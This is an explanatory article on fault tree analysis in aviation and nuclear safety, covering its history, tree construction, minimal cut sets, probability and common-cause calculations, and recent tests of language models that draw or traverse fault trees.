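# Fault tree analysis in accident investigation and risk assessment: aviation, nuclear power and the limits set by software

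## What a fault tree is and where it came from

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a technical system could reach a particular unwanted state, such as a burst pressure tank or a reactor core without cooling. The analyst writes that state at the top of a diagram, adds below it the failures that could cause it, then the causes of those failures, and continues down until going further is unnecessary or impossible. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Aircraft makers and nuclear regulators later adopted it to estimate the risk of possible accidents, and investigators use the same kind of diagram after an accident to sort its possible causes.

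Bell's engineers explained the idea with a household water heater. Their text survives as a reprint in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* of 1963, and the example is about as small as a useful fault tree gets. A gas burner heats the tank. A temperature sensor signals a controller, and the controller opens or shuts the gas valve. Should the burner stay on too long, a relief valve lets the pressure out. The tank can still burst, in the following way:

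- The tank ruptures if both of these happen (AND gate):
  - A: the relief valve fails to open
  - The burner goes on heating the water, which needs any one of these (OR gate):
    - B: the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller
    - C: the controller fails to signal the gas valve
    - D: the gas valve fails to close

The rupture is the top event, the unwanted outcome whose causes the tree sets out. A, B, C and D are basic events, causes that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst chooses where to stop, and Bell's engineers pointed out that one could split the relief valve into its own parts. Gates are the logical connectors between events. The event above an AND gate occurs only when all the gate's inputs occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs when at least one does.

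Because the gates are plain logic, the whole tree fits on one line of algebra, with multiplication standing for "and" and addition for "or":

F = A(B + C + D) = AB + AC + AD

Each of the three terms on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, with no unnecessary events. A, B and C together would also burst the tank, but that combination is not minimal because A and B are enough without C.

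The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without numbers. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, advise looking first for sets with only one member, since a single failure can then cause the accident. The heater has no such set, but its relief valve belongs to all three sets, so keeping that valve in order guards against every route. A set of identical parts also deserves suspicion, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all.

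Bell's engineers also noticed that the order of failures matters, which the algebra of an ordinary AND gate leaves out. If the controls fail while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement, and somebody presumably shuts off the gas. The danger arises when the controls fail after the relief valve has already failed without anyone knowing.

More generally, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) stress in *Fault Tree Handbook* that a tree covers only the faults that lead to its own top event, and of those only the ones the analyst finds credible. The heater tree, for example, does not show that a tank can also burst because its wall has corroded. They also stress that the tree itself is a qualitative model. Engineers often add probabilities after working out the logic, but the logic can be useful alone.

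### Starting from the parts, and running forward

Most other safety methods work in the opposite direction. In the best known, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer starts with a list of parts and writes down how each one can fail and what each failure would do to the system.

Vesely and colleagues work through a case with two amplifiers in parallel, either of which can carry the signal. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes "open", which is harmless as long as the other one works. In 5% it shorts and disables the system. The remaining 5% covers 28 assorted faults, and to be safe the analyst assumes that they all disable the system too. Each amplifier therefore has two critical failure modes, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000, which adds up to 2 in 10,000 for the pair.

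That table omits the case where both amplifiers go open at once. If the two fail independently, the chance is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million, so the omission hardly matters. The same omission would ruin an analysis of the water heater, because every rupture on its tree takes two failures. An engineer who checked one part at a time would find no failure that bursts the tank. Checking every pair is impractical in a large system because 1,000 parts make almost 500,000 pairs, even before counting combinations of three. A fault tree analyst starts from the rupture and looks only at combinations that lead to it.

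To build a fault tree, the analyst has to know in advance which harmful outcome to analyse. A part-by-part review can find a harmful effect that nobody had thought to put at the top of a tree. It is also cheaper, and Vesely and colleagues concede that a full fault tree is not worth the expense for probably the vast majority of systems.

An event tree runs forward as well, but from an initial fault through the safeguards meant to contain it. The standard example starts with a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor. The analyst then considers whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling works, and whether the systems that remove radioactivity and heat from the containment building work. Each safeguard can succeed or fail, so four safeguards give up to sixteen paths, each with its own outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use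 of Event Trees* (1975) traces the form to the decision trees of business analysts. The study team changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and leave people few decisions.

The two kinds of tree meet in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a study that estimates how often accidents of each kind will happen. For a path on which the emergency cooling fails but the containment holds, the calculation is:

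frequency of the path = frequency of the pipe break × probability that cooling fails, given the break × probability that containment holds, given both

Operating records may supply the first number but seldom the second, since a plant may never have had to use its emergency cooling in a real accident. The analyst therefore draws a fault tree with "emergency cooling fails" as its top event and calculates the probability of that event from the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and power supplies, for which data exist.

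The failure probabilities along a path can depend on one another. If two safeguards share a power supply, one electrical fault disables both, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities would make the path seem much less likely than it is. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore want fault trees detailed enough to show what the systems share. Logically, each path is an AND gate, and an OR gate joins all the paths that end in the same way. A PRA of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of such paths and hundreds of fault trees.

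### Forecasting an accident and explaining one

In all of this the top event is hypothetical, and the analyst wants to know how the accident might happen, how likely it is, and which repair or redesign would do most to prevent it. After an accident, the analyst tries to find out which of the top event's possible causes occurred. Vesely and colleagues call this backward reasoning "Sherlock Holmesian" and give accident investigation as the typical case, with the sinking of the *Titanic* as an example.

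Suppose the water heater has burst. Every minimal cut set contains A, so the relief valve is the first thing to look for in the wreckage. If it has seized shut, the sensor, the controller and the gas valve remain possible causes, and tests can rule out the ones that still work. If the relief valve opens freely at the right pressure, no cut set in the tree explains the burst, and the analyst has left out a cause, possibly the corroded wall.

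If a fault tree omits a cause, a risk assessment based on it will therefore give an estimate that is too low, and the forecaster may never find out. An accident investigator can at least check the tree against the wreckage.

A forecaster uses a fault tree to estimate the probability of the top event. An investigator already knows that the event happened, so they estimate the probability of each cause given that it did. A very rare failure can therefore be the most likely explanation if the alternatives are rarer still.

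Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a use that falls between these. When a part has broken but the accident has not happened, engineers can mark the part as failed in the tree and look for the action that best limits the danger.

### From Minuteman to the NASA handbook

Accounts of the origin differ by a year or two. In a set of slides, Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, working with A. Mearns, and dates the work to about 1961. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, dates the method to 1962 but the water-heater drawing to 1963. The drawing appears in the Bell report that Boeing reprinted, dated 15 September 1962, so both the method and the drawing existed by then. The work could plausibly have started in 1961.

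Bell had to find the parts of the Minuteman launch control system whose failure would significantly raise the chance of an accidental launch. Engineers had added a launch enable system as extra protection, but they made it fail towards "armed" so that it would not leave the missiles more vulnerable to enemy action. Many single faults could therefore arm the safety switch, so the corresponding branch of Bell's fault tree consists mostly of OR gates.

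Boeing then applied the method to a later version of the missile. Seven companies, including Boeing, were to analyse their own equipment. The integrating contractor would combine the results, identify the failures that contributed too much to the risk, and recommend changes. According to Vesely and colleagues, the Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, but had to go over the entire system to draw them.

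Boeing's engineers later adapted the method to aircraft, including the planned Supersonic Transport. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for managers and designers that replaced a January 1966 edition, credits fault trees with helping to make Minuteman the "safest" missile of its kind in the Air Force's inventory. Boeing had an interest in making that claim, and the guide doesn't compare Minuteman with a missile designed without fault trees.

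Nuclear engineers had wanted such a method for years. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, proposed in 1953 to break a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combine their probabilities. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic accident probabilities this way, because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, its statisticians did not know reactors, and its engineers did not know statistics. General Electric kept working on the failure probabilities of components and systems, but admitted in 1964 that it had not succeeded in building a failure model, and later became interested in fault trees. Fault trees gave statisticians and engineers a common notation but did not guarantee that they would think of every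 path to failure.

The major test of fault tree analysis was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The team had to estimate the risk because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants of the relevant kind then running in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

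The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress later replaced as regulator, began the study with mixed motives. Wellock shows that its leaders hoped to bury an alarming 1957 report, which had estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people but gave no credible figure for how likely one was. Some of the commission's technical staff wanted a working tool for regulation.

The method was the study's more lasting result. WASH-1400 combined event trees and fault trees, and its estimate of the chance of a meltdown surprised the team that produced it. Nuclear officials had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The draft of August 1974 put the chance at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, with much of the risk coming from small pipe breaks, human error and single causes that disabled several parts at once. Despite the faults in the study's numbers, this is good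 evidence that the method can do more than confirm what its users already believe.

The commission withdrew part of its support in January 1979 because of those flaws. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that the operators misread. Regulators then returned to the study's findings.

According to their introduction, Vesely and colleagues wrote the commission's 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* as a text for a course that had run since 1975, and in line with the advice of a review group that had examined WASH-1400. The group reported in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and recommended wider use of fault trees and event trees despite its criticism of the study. The accident no doubt widened the handbook's readership, and the foreword to NASA's later handbook mentions the two together, but the 1981 introduction does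 not give it as a reason for the book.

NASA had meanwhile turned from quantified risk to FMEA and other qualitative methods. Stamatelatos and colleagues relate that early in the Apollo programme somebody made "a risk, or reliability, calculation of some sort" of the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and that NASA changed its approach because the result was unacceptably low. Bartel gives a different reason, that the numbers in NASA's fault trees were highly uncertain. Both reasons could be true, since a discouraging figure is easier to drop when nobody knows how accurate it is, but both accounts were written decades later and neither gives the figure.

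The timing was awkward for the nuclear industry because WASH-1400 credited many of its methods to the Defense Department and NASA, and opponents of nuclear power could reply that NASA was backing away from those methods.

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 led NASA to return slowly to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 2002, in the foreword to the agency's handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues still described PRA as something NASA aimed to add to its repertoire. They updated the 1981 text with fuller treatment of human error and common-cause failures, and added a chapter on "dynamic" fault trees for systems in which the order of failures matters, as it does in Bell's water heater.

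## Building the tree and finding the combinations that cause the accident

An analyst begins a fault tree by wording the top event, which Vesely and colleagues want to state both what goes wrong and when. In their example, "doorbell fault" would be a useless top event because a doorbell can stay silent when someone presses the button, ring when nobody is there, or keep ringing after the button is released. Each of these failures needs its own tree because their causes can differ. A flat battery, for instance, can silence the bell but cannot make it ring by itself.

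The "when" matters because equipment can cause harm while working perfectly. If an attendant raises a drawbridge at the wrong moment, the machinery has worked as it should, so Vesely and colleagues call this a fault but not a failure. A failure is a component not doing its job, while a fault is any state that is wrong at that moment, so every failure is also a fault. Describing a fault properly can take a long sentence, and they advise analysts to draw a bigger box if the description doesn't fit.

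The analyst also has to decide what belongs to the system, which depends on the problem. Someone who can't hear the telephone from the far end of the house need only examine the telephone, but someone with static on the line has to include the cables outside. The limit of resolution sets how finely the system is divided into parts. If the analyst wants to calculate a probability, it makes sense to stop at components for which failure data exist. Time and money also limit the analysis, so a household with a poor television picture does better to check the direction of its antenna than to study the ionosphere, even though both affect reception.

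### One step at a time

The analyst writes the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event below it. The causes are sufficient if, combined as the gate specifies, they always produce the event, and necessary if the event cannot happen without them. Keeping to immediate causes is the hard part, because people tend to skip intermediate ones.

Suppose that device D receives a signal from B or C, either of which is enough, and passes it on to E. The top event is "no signal to E", and its immediate cause is "no output from D". That has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate: D has an input but produces no output, or D has no input. Writing "no input to D" directly under the top event would miss the first of these. The analyst then traces "no input to D" back to B and C, which go under an AND gate because D lacks an input only when neither sends a signal. Vesely and colleagues call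 this practice of moving back one immediate cause at a time the "Think Small" rule.

At each event, the analyst checks whether a component failure could account for it. If so, the analyst places an OR gate under the event, with up to three kinds of cause. In a primary fault, the component fails under conditions it should withstand, such as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. In a secondary fault, the conditions exceed the design limits, such as when excess pressure bursts a sound tank. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because of a wrong signal. If no component failure could account for the event, the analyst looks for its immediate causes elsewhere in the system and uses whichever kind of gate fits.

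Under the No Miracles rule, the analyst must assume that a part keeps working normally if its normal operation lets the fault spread. In the water heater, for example, the analyst may not assume that the gas supply will fail just before the tank bursts. If a part would stop the fault by working normally, as the heater's relief valve would, the tree must also include that part's failure, usually under an AND gate.

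To keep the tree tidy, the analyst must also define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them, and write an event between one gate and the next. A gate connected directly to another gate often means the analyst has not understood what happens in between.

Each input to an OR gate should be a more specific version of the event above it, as "valve closed through human error" is of "valve closed". If an input would produce the event above only in combination with something else, an AND gate is missing.

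### The pressure tank

Vesely and colleagues apply these rules to a pump that fills a tank from a reservoir and takes 60 seconds to bring it to full pressure. At that point a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to relay K2, an electrically operated switch. K2's contacts open, which stops the pump motor. An outlet valve then empties the tank, the pressure switch closes, and the cycle repeats.

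To start the system, an operator briefly presses a button, S1. This closes another relay, K1, which holds itself closed and supplies current to the pressure switch and, through it, to K2. As a backup, a timer relay opens if the pressure switch sticks and current flows continuously for 60 seconds. K1 then opens, and the system should shut down.

The top event is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". Leaving out wiring, plumbing and most secondary faults, the tree reads:

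- The tank ruptures if either of these happens (OR gate):
  - T: the tank itself fails at normal pressure
  - The pump runs for more than 60 seconds because K2's contacts stay closed, for either of these reasons (OR gate):
    - K2: the contacts stick
    - K2 still receives current, which needs both of these (AND gate):
      - S: the pressure switch fails to open
      - Current still reaches the pressure switch, for any one of these reasons (OR gate):
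        - S1: the start button sticks closed
        - K1: the contacts of relay K1 stick
        - R: the timer relay fails to open

The No Miracles rule applies near the top of the tree, where the analyst assumes that extra pumping always bursts the tank, even though a strong tank might survive some of it. The pump is not a basic event because a pump that runs while it has power has not failed. The cause must be in whatever keeps the power on.

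In algebra, the tree becomes:

Top event = T + K2 + S(S1 + K1 + R) = T + K2 + S·S1 + S·K1 + S·R

So there are five minimal cut sets, two with one member and three with two. The handbook's commentary at one point mistakenly lists S·K2 in place of S·R, but S·K2 is not minimal because K2 is enough by itself.

### Reading the cut sets before there are numbers

The cut sets show that a failure of K2 can defeat both protections against overfilling, the pressure switch and the timer. Each works by cutting the current to K2, but that has no effect if K2's contacts have stuck together.

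T is also a single-event set, but K2 is more worrying because moving parts generally fail far more often than passive ones such as tanks, and the probabilities in the handbook support this. Vesely and colleagues suggest replacing K2 with "a pair of relays in parallel", presumably meaning two relays that back each other up. Wiring the contacts in parallel would make failure more likely, because either set could stick and keep the pump running. The contacts have to be in series, so that both would have to stick.

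Their more serious criticism is that the timer monitors the controls instead of the pressure, which is the source of the danger. They would replace the timer with a relief valve on the tank. If V stands for the relief valve failing to open, the cut sets become T, K2·V and S·V. Unless the tank itself is weak, a rupture then requires two failures, as in Bell's water heater. The change puts an AND gate near the top of the tree, which Vesely and colleagues recommend as a general design principle.

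One can also invert the algebra to find the smallest sets of parts that guarantee safety if they all work. The original tank is safe if the tank, K2 and the pressure switch all work. It is also safe if the tank, K2, the button, K1 and the timer relay all work. K2 is in both sets, which again shows that its failure alone can cause the accident.

Analysts usually rank cut sets by size. If each basic event has a probability of about one in a thousand, each extra event makes a set about a thousand times less likely. This is a rough guide, since the failure probabilities of real components differ widely, and it assumes the events are independent.

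Another of the handbook's examples involves failures that may not be independent. A control box runs three motors for a 60-second test, and each motor has a timer that should stop it if it runs over. One minimal cut set for an overrun has four members: the relay that controls the test sticks closed, and all three timers fail. This combination is unlikely if the failures are independent. But if the timers are identical and share a defect, that defect can disable all three, so the cut set effectively has only two members, the stuck relay and the shared defect.

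To find such sets in a large tree, analysts label every component with details such as its manufacturer, location, maintainer and sensitivity to floods or earthquakes. A computer then picks out the minimal cut sets whose members all share a label. Engineers have to judge which of these sets are real dangers, and Vesely and colleagues call this step the most difficult and time-consuming. If the test relay and the timers come from different manufacturers, however, the four members do not all share a manufacturer label, and the computer passes over the set. A sensible search would also look for sets in which only some members share a label.

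### Solving large trees

For a small tree, an engineer can do the algebra by hand. Top-down expansion starts with the top event and replaces each event with its causes until only basic events remain. Working up from the basic events takes longer but also gives the cut sets of every event in between.

Usually some basic events appear in more than one branch, and the algebra has to remove the duplicates. Say a reactor receives its water through one valve, from two pumps, either of which is enough. A is the failure of one pump, B the failure of the other, and C the valve failing closed. A roundabout but correct tree for "no water reaches the reactor" might give:

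(A + B + C)(C + AB) = AC + AAB + BC + BAB + CC + CAB

Two rules simplify the expression. An event combined with itself is the same event, so CC = C and AAB = AB. And if C alone is enough, any longer combination that contains C is redundant. The expression reduces to C + AB, which means that either the valve fails or both pumps do.

Large trees produce too many combinations for this. Even in a fuller version of the pressure tank tree, one AND gate has eight possible causes on one side and three on the other, which makes 24 pairs. An AND gate over five branches with ten causes each gives 100,000 combinations. Many programs therefore keep only sets with up to two or three members. This cutoff would discard the set with the three timers, so Vesely and colleagues suggest looking selectively for larger sets that a common cause might trigger.

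A binary decision diagram takes the basic events one at a time in a fixed order and branches on whether each has occurred, which avoids writing out every combination. For the pressure tank, one might start with T. If the tank has failed, the top event has occurred and the path ends. If not, the next check is K2, which also causes a rupture if it has stuck. If K2 has not stuck, the next check is S. If the pressure switch works, the path ends without a rupture. If it has failed, the checks go on to S1, K1 and R, and any one of those failures means a rupture. These six checks cover all 64 combinations of working and failed parts, and the failed parts on each of the five paths to a rupture form one of the five minimal cut sets.

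A path can also give a set that is not minimal. If the diagram starts with S1, one path to a rupture runs through "S1 has stuck", "S works" and "T has failed", which gives the set S1·T. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard extra step that removes such sets. The order of events in the diagram also affects its size, sometimes greatly, and researchers are still looking for better ways to choose it. Even so, Basgöze and colleagues applied the technique to a collection of 215 trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events. Parts of a tree where the order of failures matters need other methods.

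### Common mistakes

Vesely and colleagues often set the pressure tank as a class exercise. The most frequent mistake is to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which seems natural because the switch is there to prevent the rupture. This skips K2 and so loses the most important cut set in the tree, and nothing in the finished tree shows that a branch is missing.

Giving one event two names is just as damaging. Suppose the reactor's valve is labelled C in one branch and D in the other. The algebra then gives AB + AD + BC + CD, which suggests that no single failure can stop the water, although failure of the valve alone would.

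The opposite mistake is to merge events that only look alike. In the control box, the event "relay K1 fails to open" appears in two places. If the test relay has stuck, all three motors overrun, so any of the three timers can cut the current to K1, and all three must fail for the current to continue. If only the second motor's relay has stuck, that motor's timer has to cut the current, so one timer failure is enough. An analyst who copied the first branch into the second place would turn a cut set of two into a set of four and make the accident look less likely than it is. Stating in every event the conditions under which it occurs prevents this.

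### Language models as analysts

Drawing fault trees takes expert time, and several groups have tried to use large language models to do it. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four short system descriptions, including a tank with overfill protection much like the pressure tank. GPT-4 typically got as far as the relay, which students tend to skip, but did not work out what could keep it energised. For an aircraft cabin air system that needed both air-conditioning packs, it consistently put the two pack failures under an AND gate, although losing either pack is enough to make the system fail. A usable draft generally took five to ten corrections, and the researchers' colleagues mostly still preferred that to starting from nothing.

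Results two years later are much better. *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests a customised GPT model on a reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, for which experts had already drawn a tree. Kim and Kim gave the model a piping diagram, a written description, a list of failure modes, failure data and strict modelling conventions. The model's tree loaded directly into a commercial risk assessment program and matched the experts' tree, with 6,184 minimal cut sets and the same top event probability. All 20 independent runs gave the same result. Kim and Kim also report agreement on several other systems of the same reactor type, but don't give the figures.

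This is good evidence that a language model can build a correct fault tree for a well-documented system. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can identify failures that nobody has listed, because the researchers supplied the failure modes and the common-cause groups.

One of their conventions would also need changing for other systems. The model had to turn parts in series into OR gates and parts in parallel into AND gates. This works for a system that has to deliver water, since one blocked valve stops the flow through a pipe, but it is wrong when the danger is a flow that won't stop. In that case, two relay contacts in series, as in the repair to K2, belong under an AND gate.

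In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (2026), Kim, Souza and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory list the usual defects when a model writes a tree directly from a description, including missing components and, as in the earlier valve mistake, inconsistent names for the same component. In their design, the model first compiles an inventory of functions, components and failure modes. An engineer corrects the inventory, and fixed rules then convert it into gates. They propose to grade the result by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree, since two trees can look different and have the same logic. They have not yet reported test results.

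Comparing a model's fault tree with an expert's rewards the model for repeating the expert's omissions. In *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, Shentu and Trapp (2026) prefer to leave the analyst in charge and have the model suggest missing causes. That seems the better use of a model when the system being analysed is new and nobody has a reliable list of its failure modes.

Following a finished tree to find a fault is a different skill, which *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests in language models. It contains 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes, on subjects from elevators to satellites. Experts wrote three of them, and language models wrote the rest for experts to check. In each of 3,130 test cases, the model receives a whole tree as text and questions a simulated user about the symptoms. The user answers vaguely and, partway through, takes back an earlier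 answer. The model passes only if it finds exactly the right set of faults. An average case takes about 41 turns.

Wang and colleagues ran five models on a sample of 372 cases. The table gives the percentage that each model solved, by the number of underlying faults:

| Model | 1–2 faults | 3–4 faults | 5 or more | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 50 | 41 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 50 | 44 | 53 |
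| GPT-5 | 57 | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 38 | 31 | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 28 | 25 | 29 |

Gemini leads Claude by three cases, so the order at the top means little. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The models made more mistakes in keeping track of a long conversation than in the logic of AND and OR. For four of the five, the most common error was poor planning, such as repeating a question the user had already answered. DeepSeek solved 59% of cases when the user never took anything back and 41% when the user did. In a small, easier test, Wang and colleagues named the basic faults and asked only for the paths connecting them to the top event. DeepSeek got every path right in 97% of the trees, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in all of them.

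GPT-5.5 managed this only when it was given the trees as text. It traced no paths correctly when given the same trees as images. For now, engineers with old fault tree drawings would do well to convert them to text before giving them to the model.

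## Putting probabilities on the tree

Once an analyst has the minimal cut sets, estimating how likely the top event is takes a probability for each basic event and two rules, one for each kind of gate. For events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B given A) is the probability of B if A has happened. Mathematicians call "A and B" the intersection of the events and "A or B" their union. If the events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so the analyst multiplies P(A) by P(B). If B always happens when A does, P(B given A) is 1, and the AND gate gives no protection. The subtraction in the formula for the union avoids double-counting the cases in which both events happen.

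For a whole tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and usually just adds up the results:

P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the minimal cut sets. This "rare-event approximation" leaves out the subtraction, which hardly matters when the probabilities are small. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one is 0.0199, and the approximation gives 0.02. According to Vesely and colleagues, a result below 0.1 is generally within 10% of the true value, and any error is on the high side. For more likely events, a binary decision diagram gives the exact answer, because no two of its paths can occur together and their probabilities can be added without any subtraction.

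### Failure rates and exposure time

For most components, the analyst starts from a failure rate, written λ (lambda), and an exposure time t, the period during which the part can fail and so contribute to the top event:

P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

P is the probability that a part that works at the start fails within time t, and e is about 2.718. The short form is accurate to within 5% when P is below 0.1. Both forms assume a constant failure rate, which ignores early failures from bad manufacture and late ones from wear. Vesely and colleagues consider this good enough for order-of-magnitude results and recommend more elaborate models to anyone who needs accuracy better than a factor of ten. For a part that fails when it is needed, whatever its age, the analyst instead uses a probability of failure per demand.

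The exposure time is easy to get wrong. A standby pump can fail while it waits and again while it runs, usually at different rates, so the analyst has to match each rate with its own period. A latent failure, one that stays hidden until an inspection or a second failure reveals it, has an exposure time that goes back to the last inspection. Just after a test, the probability that the part has failed is close to zero. It then climbs to about λT just before the next test, where T is the interval between tests. The average is halfway:

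q ≈ λT/2

The symbol q is the average unavailability, the probability that the part is out of action at a random moment when the system needs it. Strictly, repair time adds slightly to q. If an alarm reveals the failure at once, only the time until the part is back in service counts, and q is about λ multiplied by that time.

If the relief valve on Bell's water heater seizes at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour and somebody tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), q is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.044. With monthly tests, q drops to about 0.0037. If the controls leave the burner on once in ten years, the tank will burst about once in 230 years with yearly tests and once in 2,700 years with monthly ones. These figures include only cases in which the valve has failed before the controls do.

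The formula slightly overstates the benefit of the monthly test because it assumes that a test finds every failure and that a repaired part is as good as new. Vesely and colleagues admit that this is optimistic. Tests can also cause failures, for example when a technician forgets to put a valve back in its normal position.

### The pressure tank in numbers

Vesely and colleagues give the following failure probabilities for the pressure tank system, where 10⁻⁵ means 1 in 100,000: 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tank (T), 3 × 10⁻⁵ each for the two relays (K1 and K2) and the start button (S1), and 10⁻⁴ each for the pressure switch (S) and the timer relay (R). Assuming independence, the five minimal cut sets come out as follows:

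| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | – | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| T | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| S·R | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03% |
| S·S1 | 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |
| S·K1 | 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |

The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 29,000. (The handbook mistakenly prints 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, and NASA's handbook repeated the error 21 years later.) The component probabilities have no stated exposure time, so we can't tell whether the total is the risk per hour, per year or over the tank's lifetime. The shares of the risk are more useful, with relay K2 accounting for six-sevenths and all the combinations of two failures together for less than a thousandth.

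The recommended redesign replaces the timer with a relief valve, so the cut sets become T, K2·V and S·V, where V is the valve failing to open. WASH-1400 put the probability of V at about 10⁻⁵ per demand. The total is then 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹, which is a seventh of the original risk. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the tank itself, so adding another backup for the controls would waste money.

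Analysts use several measures of how much a basic event matters. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing it. Its risk achievement worth is the factor by which the top event's probability would rise if the basic event were certain to happen. For the pressure switch, which appears in three cut sets:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (1.6 × 10⁻⁸) / (3.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0005

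Risk achievement worth = (1.95 × 10⁻⁴) / (3.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 5.6

Setting the probability of S to 1 raises the total to 1.95 × 10⁻⁴, because a failure of T, K2, S1, K1 or R alone then bursts the tank. The switch normally contributes only 0.05% of the risk, so an engineer looking for something to redesign can leave it alone. But a supervisor who wants to keep pumping with a stuck switch until a spare arrives should know that the stuck switch makes a rupture more than five times as likely.

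Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. The events' importances also tend to differ by factors of ten or more, so their ranking is often reliable even when the data are poor.

### Common-cause failure

The calculation so far has treated failures as independent. For backup systems, this assumption often causes the largest error. Suppose a tank has two identical pressure switches, and either one can stop the pump. Each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, both switches fail with probability p² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

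The beta-factor model splits each switch's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both switches, such as a manufacturing defect or a technician who miscalibrates the pair. The rest are independent. Then:

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

If β is 0.01, the independent part is 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ and the common part is 10⁻⁶. The pair then fails about once in a million demands, 100 times as often as simple multiplication would give. If β is 0.1, it fails about once in 100,000. A third identical switch would cut the independent part to about 10⁻¹² but leave the common part unchanged, so in this model it would barely reduce the overall failure probability. A switch that works on a different principle might help much more.

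In practice, a common cause may disable only two of three parts. More complex models allow for this, but they need more data. Stamatelatos and colleagues use 1% only as an illustration. They suggest that analysts without good data try a deliberately high value, and look for a better one only if the top event is sensitive to it. Their examples of real common causes include check valves that workers had installed backwards, an error that went unnoticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards.

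In the tree, the common cause becomes its own basic event, joined by an OR gate to the AND gate for the independent failures. It should cover only causes that the tree doesn't already show. If both switches depend on one power supply, that supply's failure needs its own basic event, and including it in β as well would count it twice.

Common-cause failure also reduces the benefit of repairing relay K2 by adding a second relay with its contacts in series. If the two relays were independent, both would stick with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. With β at 0.01, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, over 300 times higher. That is still a hundredth of the probability for a single relay, so the second relay is worth having. Vesely and colleagues caution that when every cut set in a tree has two or more members, the calculated total is useful for comparing designs but not as an absolute figure.

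### Where the numbers come from

The best source of a failure rate is the operating record of the same component in the same use. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the alternatives, from best to worst, as the record of a similar component, life tests, the supplier's own data, specialised databases and standard reliability handbooks.

Safety equipment often has no useful record because it seldom fails or seldom operates. Sample data from the Space Shuttle's risk assessment include a burst disk, a seal meant to give way under excess pressure, with zero recorded failures and zero hours of exposure. The analysts still gave it a leakage rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about a 1 in 180 chance of a leak during a 217.5-hour mission. They based their rates on historical data and expert opinion, and the historical data for the disk must have come from another component.

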